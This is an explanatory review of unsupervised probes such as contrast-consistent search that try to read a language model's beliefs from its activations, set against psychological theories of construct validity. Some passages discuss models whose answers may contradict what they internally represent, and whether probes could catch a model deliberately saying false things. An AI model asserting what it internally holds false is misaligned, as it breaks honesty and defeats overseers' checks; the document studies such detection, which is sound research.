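# Construct validity of unsupervised probes for belief in language models

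## Reading belief from a model's activations: the measurement problem

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to read from them whether the model treats a given sentence as true. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations and never the text. Some probes learn from sentences that people have labeled true or false. Unsupervised probes learn without these labels, and their inventors hoped they would reveal what the model itself believes. It is hard to check whether they do, because nobody can look up a model's beliefs and compare them with the probe's output.

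### Activations, directions and scores

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts the next word. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then processes these lists through a long series of computations called layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list and passes the list through a small neural network. The model bases its prediction only on the last token's list at the last layer, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The numbers in a token's list at a given layer are its activations. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activations at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence, and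 probes for truth usually read them there.

A real list has thousands of entries. Suppose it had two. Each sentence would then be a point on a sheet of graph paper, a simplification that Herrmann and Levinstein also use. A direction is a line across the sheet, and projecting a point onto the line gives one number, the point's position along it. For the direction (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second. Here are six sentences with invented activations:

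| Sentence | True? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | yes | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Paris is in France. | yes | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| 22 + 59 = 81. | yes | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| Cats are reptiles. | no | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Paris is in Spain. | no | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 22 + 59 = 237. | no | (−1, 0) | −0.8 |

A linear probe consists of a direction and a cut-off, and it labels a sentence "true" if the sentence's activation scores above the cut-off along that direction. With the cut-off at 2.5, the probe classifies five of six sentences correctly, an accuracy of 83%. With the cut-off at 4, it classifies only four correctly, although the activations and the direction are the same.

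Researchers judge the direction separately from the cut-off by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. The table gives nine pairs of one true and one false sentence, and the true sentence scores higher in eight of them. The exception pairs the correct sum, at 2.0, with the false claim that cats are reptiles, at 2.2. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, whereas guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the direction would change the sign of every score and give an AUROC of 1/9, so a value far below 0.5 means that the probe separates true from false sentences well but ranks them in reverse. This often happens with label-free probes because nothing in their training marks which end of the direction stands for "true".

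Probes can score impressively on real models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a labelled probe that Bürger and colleagues built on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. It classified unambiguous statements it had not seen before as true or false with 94% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark had already concluded from labelled probes, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements along a direction. It remains unclear whether that direction carries belief or something else that true sentences have in common.

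### Truth, belief, assertion and likelihood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, answered that you may develop arthritis, which Lin and colleagues count as false.

Whether the sentence about knuckles is true is a medical question that doesn't depend on any model. A model asserts the sentence if it gives it as its answer, as GPT-3 did, at least under that prompt. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to these words in their context. People often repeat the claim about knuckles, so the sentence is likely text, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-3 produced it. They call a false answer with high likelihood in the training text an "imitative falsehood". Belief would be the model's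 own internal judgment of whether the sentence is true, which it computes and can use when producing text. What such a judgment would need to count as a belief is a separate question.

We don't know what GPT-3 believes about knuckles. It may have absorbed the misconception from the web and answered in line with that belief. Or it may have internally represented the claim as false and given the answer anyway, because such texts tend to continue that way. The output is the same in both cases. Lin and colleagues note in a footnote that, given the state of interpretability research at the time, nobody could systematically determine whether a model really "knows" an answer that it fails to give.

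Each of the four properties can vary without the others. The knuckle sentence is likely text in an article that goes on to debunk it, even though nobody there asserts it. Likelihood can also vary among texts that are neither true nor false. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses a data set named "likely", made of non-factual text that researchers sorted only by whether a model assigns the tokens high probability. A model can also be wrong without any internal sign of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict the correctness of its answers better than plain features of the prompt do. The activations added at most three percentage points. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation.

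The difference between what a model asserts and other signs of what it believes is most visible in role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer examples for each of 15 historical characters. The models almost always took on the identities. The researchers then used labelled truth probes to score claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by 0.05. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended the claim only 14% of the time.

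The probe scores do not establish that the model went on disbelieving in the aether while asserting it. After the training, the old errors scored 0.43, nearly halfway to "true", and a rise of 0.05 accounts for little of that. Errors that many people once wrote down in earnest may score higher than ordinary falsehoods for reasons unrelated to belief. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

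When a person's answers are unreliable, there are other ways to learn what they believe. For example, if they can choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, their choice shows which they think is more probable. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about money. A model also has hardly any behaviour apart from its text. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it, which no psychologist can do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for belief there. They compare a probe to someone who must infer from a brain scan alone whether the person in the scanner thinks a claim is true.

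Researchers dispute how much a model's activations reveal beyond its outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models 1,700 factual questions, such as who is married to whom or which label released a record. They ranked the answers to each question once by the model's output probabilities and once by a probe trained with labels. They scored each ranking by how often a correct answer placed above an incorrect one, the same pairwise comparison that underlies the AUROC. The probe scored higher in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, with gaps from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

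Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*. They fitted a direction to 50 labelled questions in each of 12 models. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the direction did worse than the model's own choice of a letter in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 points. But on TruthfulQA, the source of the knuckle question, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points, and had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. The two studies differ in their questions and in how they let the models answer, so both may be right. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a model's output and its activations are most likely to disagree on popular misconceptions, and that the output's disadvantage there seems to be shrinking in larger models.

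### Why labels do not settle the matter

All the probes described so far learned from labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a concept probe as a classifier that learns to predict a concept from another model's internal representation. Training one requires a labelling function, a rule that gives every input its correct value. No such rule exists for belief. Researchers instead have labels for whether a statement is true according to annotators or reference works.

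Suppose that GPT-3 believes the knuckle story, which is labeled "false". A probe that accurately tracked the model's belief would score the sentence as true, and training would count that as an error and shift the probe's direction away from belief. The same would happen if the annotators believed the story and labeled it "true" but the model did not believe it. The probe would then score the sentence as false, and training would count that as an error even though the score matched both the model's belief and the facts.

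*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a version of this problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, learns from human answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same video. If the people answering ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake. If they never do, both reporters fit the data equally well. Their answers then differ only when someone swaps the diamond for a fake in a way that no human viewer could notice, and nobody can supply labels for such cases.

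The obvious remedy of labelling only easy statements, on which people agree and which the model surely has right, leaves truth correlated with other properties. The true statements are also the ones that textbooks contain and that most people would accept. Most labelled data sets take roughly this approach. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail even on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the probes may have found "other features that correlate with truth" in the training data.

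Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the first and most direct case for doing without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argue that a model trained to imitate human text learns human errors, and that a model trained to please human raters learns whatever errors the raters can't detect. Larger models will have the same problem because it comes from the training objective. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations, without using labels or the model's outputs. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers to a question probabilities that sum to one. They reasoned that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Across ten data sets, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

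Later work gives this motive some support by showing that labels can hold a model below what it knows, though it trains the whole model rather than a probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained models without human labels and did about as well as with them on several tasks, including TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), adds a task on which models far surpass people, guessing an author's gender from a writing sample. Training without labels clearly beat human supervision on that task.

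The methods are nonetheless fragile. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them, including CCS, on data in which some feature was more prominent than truth, data with few false examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method performed reliably under any of these conditions.

The argument for label-free probes also has a gap that better algorithms will not close. Burns and colleagues fitted their probe without labels but used labels to score it, so the four-point gain they report is a gain in agreement with answers that people hold to be correct. Canavan and colleagues score their probes the same way and note that real tasks beyond human ability would have no such answers. A high score therefore shows that a probe agrees with people on questions people can answer, but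 not that it would report the model's belief when that belief is wrong.

### The parallel with psychological tests

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from questionnaire scores, which may also reflect tiredness. An attribute that can only be inferred from scores is called a construct. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes what scores signify as the central concern of the tradition behind tests of intelligence, personality and attitudes. Belief in a language model is also a construct, because even researchers with access to every activation must infer what the activations mean.

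An algebraic example from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), applied here to belief, shows why a high AUROC cannot establish that a score measures only belief. Let B be 1 if the model believes a sentence and 0 if it does not, and let L be 1 if the sentence is likely text and 0 if it is not. A score equal to B separates believed sentences from the rest perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. A mixed score equal to B + 0.5L also has an AUROC of 1, because believed sentences get 1 or 1.5 and all others get 0 or 0.5. But if a sentence is reworded from unlikely to likely text and the model's belief does not change, the mixed score still rises by 0.5.

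Klein found that labelled probes for a simpler concept than belief, whether a restaurant review praises the service, also picked up opinions of the food. In the training reviews, opinions of the service and the food mostly agreed. Several probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B detected praise for the service equally well, as measured by AUROC. But changing only what a review said about the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service.

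Klein had labels for service and for food, and could rewrite one while leaving the other unchanged. There are no labels for belief, so we can't compute an AUROC against them. It is therefore unclear how anyone could know whether a direction found without labels measures what a model believes or another feature that correlates with it.

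## How label-free probes find a direction

A probe trained without labels needs some other objective. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, trains the probe to give two opposite answers probabilities that add up to one. Most later label-free probes also start from pairs of opposite answers, even when they use a different method to find the direction.

### Contrast pairs and mean subtraction

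CCS starts from a list of questions with two mutually exclusive answers. Researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The answers can also be other opposites. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, and ended one copy with "positive" and the other with "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but CCS receives no information about which. People still have to prepare the material, because even CCS requires data sets with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out.

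The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each. The two sets of activations differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and only one of them is true. The difference between the words may be much the larger of the two. Here is an invented example in which the first activation depends only on the answer word and the second only on truth:

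| Text | True? | Activations | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | no | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Spain? Yes | no | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Spain? No | yes | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that used only the first activation would give opposite scores to the two texts of every pair, so it would obey the probability rule perfectly, but its scores would contain no information about cats or Paris. To prevent this, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts, which gives (5, 0), and subtracts that average from each of them. It does the same for the "No" texts, whose average is (−5, 0). In the last column, only the difference between true and false texts remains. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they consider this less essential.

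In real activations, the answer word may affect some texts more than others, but subtracting an average removes only the average effect. The subtraction also requires "Yes" to be right for some questions and wrong for others. Otherwise, it would remove the effect of truth along with the effect of the word.

### The loss

CCS next turns each text's activations into a probability. It projects them onto a direction, whose entries are called weights, and adds a constant *b*, called the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes 0.9 and −2.2 becomes 0.1. In the invented example, weights of (0, 2.2) and a bias of 0 would give both true texts a probability of 0.9 and both false texts 0.1.

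To find good weights, CCS minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the probabilities break certain requirements. Write p₊ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p₋ for the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss for one pair has two parts:

- consistency loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, which would be useless for answering questions. The confidence loss penalises this, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Neither part is enough alone: giving every text a probability of 0 would remove the confidence loss entirely, but it would bring the consistency loss to 1. Some worked cases:

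| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The row with 0.4 twice is a useful benchmark. If all the weights are zero, the probe ignores the activations and gives every text the same probability *k*. Its loss is then (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1, which has a minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4. A probe therefore does better than one that ignores the activations only if its average loss is below 0.2.

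The best constant is below 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, which pulls all of them downwards. They correct this by squaring the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which makes constants of 0.4 and 0.6 equally good.

CCS begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the average loss over all pairs. Different random starts can produce different probes, so Burns and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. This choice requires no labels because the loss doesn't use any.

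After training, CCS estimates the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes" by averaging two estimates, p₊ and 1 − p₋. For the pair with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes".

### Which end means "true"

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, as the table shows, so a probe that gives 0.9 to every true text and 0.2 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Reversing the first probe's direction and adjusting its bias produces the second. CCS therefore sorts the texts into two groups without identifying which group is true.

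Burns and colleagues use the test labels to choose between the two possible readings of the probe, computing the accuracy of each and reporting the higher one. This slightly inflates the results, because accuracy can never fall below 50%. On 400 test questions, the size of most of their test sets, guessing would average about 52% by this rule. The inflation shrinks as a probe gets better, and it is far too small to account for accuracies above 70%.

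Later researchers mostly also use labels to choose a probe's sign, but the labels come from different sources. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a study of models trained to make systematic errors, describes reversing a probe's weights whenever its AUROC on a separate validation set falls below 0.5. CCS is also one of the detectors in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in model output. Its implementation of CCS keeps the original loss and random restarts, and uses training labels only to decide whether to flip the score.

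Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell which group is the true one without using labels. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. If the grouping is right, exactly one of these sentences is true. The sentence "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must then be false, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate sentences joined by "and", and the probe still works on them. Burns and colleagues describe the idea in an appendix but don't use it in their evaluations.

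### Simpler searches on the same pairs

Burns and colleagues tested two other methods that use contrast pairs but no consistency loss. Both subtract the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text, after the mean subtraction described above. The two texts are nearly identical, so most of what they share cancels out, and the difference should mainly reflect which text is true.

The simpler method takes the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It then splits the pairs by whether they score above zero along that direction. If truth is the main difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, this direction should separate pairs whose answer is "Yes" from pairs whose answer is "No".

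A large spread does not always indicate importance, though. As Burns and colleagues note, enlarging the activations along some direction and shrinking the next layer's weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Their other method, bimodal salience search, avoids this problem by looking for a direction on which the scores form two tight clusters. It splits the scores at zero, adds the variances of the two halves and divides by the variance of all the scores, with lower ratios being better. For scores of −3, −2, 2 and 3, each half has a variance of 0.25 and the total variance is 6.5, so the ratio is 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08. For the more evenly spaced scores −3, −1, 1 and 3, it is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither ratio.

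Farquhar and colleagues added two-cluster k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. All of these methods have the same sign problem as CCS.

The top principal component can fail badly where CCS does well. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested both methods on Llama-2-7B with statements about which country a city is in. Both were 99% accurate on activations from the answer word. At the full stop after it, CCS still reached 98%, but the top component dropped to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The second component classified 97% of the statements correctly there, so the activations still contained the information, but truth was no longer the largest difference between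 the texts.

### What the original study found

Burns and colleagues tested six models available in 2022 on ten data sets. The data sets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence implies another, the endings of stories, questions about a passage and everyday reasoning. They used 1,000 examples from each of nine data sets and 500 from the tenth, with right answers balanced between the two options. They fitted the probes on 60% of the examples and tested them on the rest, using about nine differently worded prompts per data set.

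They compared CCS with the models' own answers, meaning whichever answer the model considered more probable. Some models lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the cut-off until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained a probe with labels to estimate how much a label-free probe could achieve at best. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over data sets and prompts:

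| Model | Own answers, calibrated | CCS | Top principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. Among the other five models, the four-point advantage of CCS comes largely from T5, where the gain is 12.7 points, and would be less than two points without it. The labelled probe's results show that the activations held much more usable information than CCS extracted. Bimodal salience search averaged 70.2%, which puts all three label-free methods within about a point of one another, so it is doubtful how much the consistency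 loss contributes.

The accuracy of CCS varied less across prompt wordings than that of the models' calibrated answers, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 points respectively. A single contrast pair was sometimes enough for good accuracy, although results with so few examples varied a lot between data sets. This experiment used the prompt on which each model's own answers were most accurate, and finding that prompt requires labels.

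A probe could score well by picking up a quirk of one data set, such as one of the two answer words being correct more often. Burns and colleagues tested this by fitting CCS on each data set and applying it to all the others. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews, where the task was to classify each review as positive or negative, averaged 71.8% across the data sets, slightly more than the 71.2% average for probes fitted and tested on the same data. A quirk of the review data could hardly explain this. However, the researchers recomputed the means they subtracted for each new data set, so only the direction was carried over.

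CCS could transfer and still merely recover the model's output in another form. To test this, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. They gave it product reviews without any blanks and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt. The model's output at the end of such a text has no obvious connection to the review's sentiment. The best answers they could extract from the outputs were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7% on the same reviews. At least in this case, the activations contained a good deal of information that the outputs did not show.

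### The misleading-prefix test

The most interesting use of such a probe would be on a model that gives false answers despite having the right information. Burns and colleagues tried to create this situation by starting the prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that Americans live for ten years on average and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

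With this prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix had much less effect on the other models' answers. RoBERTa's and GPT-J's became slightly more accurate, and the other three models' accuracy fell by less than three points. On DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for CCS and only 0.8 for the model's own answers. Averaged over the five models, CCS stayed at 71.2%, while the models' answers fell from 67.2% to 65.4%.

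Even the result for UnifiedQA is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating falsehoods. They also found that UnifiedQA's most likely next words after a film review were "positive" and "negative" without a prefix, but that the original prefix made many of the most likely words irrelevant to the review, including numbers like those in the prefix. They take this as some evidence of imitation, but a model that was simply no longer responding to the question might produce the same list.

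The result also depends on where one reads the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The 83.8% comes from the encoder. In the decoder, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as it lowered the accuracy of the answers. So the test shows that a probe can stay accurate at one point in a model while an odd prompt disrupts the output. Burns and colleagues say that they did not test whether CCS stays accurate when a model says false things on purpose.

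### Newer label-free methods

Several later methods keep the contrast pairs but change the training objective. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, require the representations of the two texts in a pair to be mirror images of each other. Suppose the mirror is the vertical axis of a graph, with the "No" text at (−2, 1) and the "Yes" text at (2, 3). CCS ignores the difference in height, because both points are two units from the axis. The new loss penalises the distance of 2 between the "Yes" text and (2, 1), the mirror image of the "No" text. The method performs about as well as CCS, and its training converges more reliably on one solution.

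Schouten and Bloem's 2025 method does not use random starts. A direction can look consistent simply because the activations hardly vary along it, since every text then gets a probability near 0.5 and every pair adds up to one. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to how far the scores spread. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two texts in a pair, so that perfect consistency means a + b = 0. The method subtracts a² + b² from (a + b)², which leaves 2ab. This is strongly negative only if the two texts lie far from zero on opposite sides. Scores of 3 and −2 give −12, but scores of 0.1 and −0.1 give only −0.02. Finding the direction with the lowest total over all pairs is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly.

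The solution also ranks all the other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs, which can reveal a problem with the data. In COPA, a data set about the likely causes and effects of events, two directions stood out. The top one separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. Across nine data sets, the method did about as well as CCS where different runs of CCS agreed, and scored between the best and worst runs where they disagreed. Schouten and Bloem also describe two proposals from 2024. Belrose and colleagues extended the top-component method with a term that favours equal scores for paraphrases, and Laurito and colleagues normalised clusters of similar activations separately.

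Another group of methods replaces human labels with the model's own judgments. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) trains the probe on the model's "Yes" or "No" answers to each statement, so the probe learns to reproduce what the model asserts. If the model repeats the misconception about cracking knuckles, that answer is treated as correct in training. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, ask the model to check a statement carefully and train the probe on activations from this check. They use the model's uncertainty as a graded label, so a doubtful verdict counts for less than a firm one. Their method outperformed earlier label-free detectors, but if the model is confident in an error, the probe is still trained on that error with a confident label.

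Internal coherence maximisation, the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of true/false labels rather than a direction. The labels should not contradict one another, and the model should be able to predict them from each other. The researchers also designed a task on which they expected the algorithm to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. It could find only a distinction that the model already associated with the question, and the same presumably holds for searches over directions.

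Contrast pairs can also target preferences rather than factual truth. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) applies label-free probes to models that judge which of two texts is better. The probes consistently beat the models' written judgments, even after calibration, and probes trained with labels did better still.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They make two versions of each statement, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", then fit an ordinary CCS probe and check whether its four probabilities are consistent. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the two "Yes" probabilities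 plus the product of the two "No" probabilities. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.14 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If it accepts both statements, with 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" and the complements for "No", the index rises to 0.77. As a control, they replace "not" in negated statements with the meaningless string "ttt", to see whether the scores depend on the negation or just on the presence of an extra word. However, their accuracy measure counts how well the probe separates harmful from safe statements, which doesn't establish whether the model thinks they are true.

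Canavan and colleagues tried to improve CCS by adding a few facts that people can easily check. They trained one probe with the CCS loss on hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also combined up to 256 random directions or principal components into a single score. In one version, each one is added or subtracted depending on whether it agrees with the combination so far. In another, those that do well on the number comparisons get more weight. The labelled comparisons also help with the sign problem, since they show which end means "true" without labels for the hard questions. These changes made the probes more robust to some distracting features, but not reliably.

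## What psychologists mean by a valid measure

Researchers have mostly judged belief probes by how often they agree with answers people already have. Psychologists call such a standard a criterion. An employer can check a test for job applicants against how well they later work, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has no good criterion, because doctors' ratings and sweaty palms are themselves imperfect signs of anxiety. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what test developers should do in such cases, and two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, then set out the idea of construct validity. Samuel Messick, Michael Kane and Denny Borsboom later gave different accounts of it, and a belief probe could be valid under one account and not another.

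### Cronbach and Meehl: a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide between them. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. If the test measured ambition, one would also expect its scores to correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do.

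Each of these steps uses a prediction about how anxiety relates to something else. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of such predictions a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Its laws can connect constructs with each other, constructs with observations, or observations with each other, and at least some must involve observations. The network also gives the construct its meaning, so on this view we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that mention it.

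Researchers validating a belief probe would have to state their predictions explicitly enough for others to accept or reject them. For example, the probe's score for a claim should rise when the model reads good evidence for it, but should not change when someone merely orders the model to deny it. Cronbach and Meehl mention a similar check on personality tests, which compares people's scores when they are told to answer truthfully with their scores when they are told to impress an employer. Researchers who disagree about what belief involves will not accept each other's results, just as a psychologist who counts repressed hostility as aggression will not accept a test that covers only open attacks.

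When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the measure, the theory or the experiment. For example, early probes trained on labelled data failed on negated sentences. They may not have measured belief, or they may have measured it while the theory wrongly assumed that a model which accepts a sentence rejects its negation. The experiment might also have been flawed, for instance because the model misread the negated sentences. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three explanations, but researchers who change the theory to fit a result must then test the new version on fresh data.

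Too much agreement with a criterion can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question that correlated at 0.95 with the age of schoolchildren. A belief probe that agreed perfectly with reference works on obscure questions would also be suspect, since the model is surely wrong about some of them. A measure can even come to be trusted more than the criterion first used to check it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers, but by 1955 it had predicted enough other things that they would trust a child's score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. Belief probes might similarly come to be trusted over labels, though no probe has yet earned that trust.

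Cronbach and Meehl also try to put numbers on validity. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity, and the true share would lie between 36% and 84%. This calculation does not apply to belief and the likelihood of a text, because the two are not independent. A model presumably believes many things because it has read them often, so a good belief probe should correlate somewhat with likelihood, and one would need a theory to say how much.

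On this account, validating a measure means only checking that predictions fit the data. Borsboom, in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that too many things can fit. If intelligence is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less crime, many attributes that are plainly not intelligence qualify. A short network of predictions about belief has the same weakness, since a direction that tracked what a well-informed person would say might satisfy most of them. Psychologists rarely build better networks. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

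### Messick: one judgment about what scores mean

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions people base on it. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, not the test. For example, the same probe might be valid for sorting simple factual sentences but not for detecting when a model lies.

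Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which would happen if researchers drew conclusions about belief in general from statements about cities. Or it can be too broad, so that something irrelevant affects the scores, as when poor readers fail a history exam because its prose is difficult. Klein's restaurant probes had this second fault, because their scores for service changed with opinions of the food.

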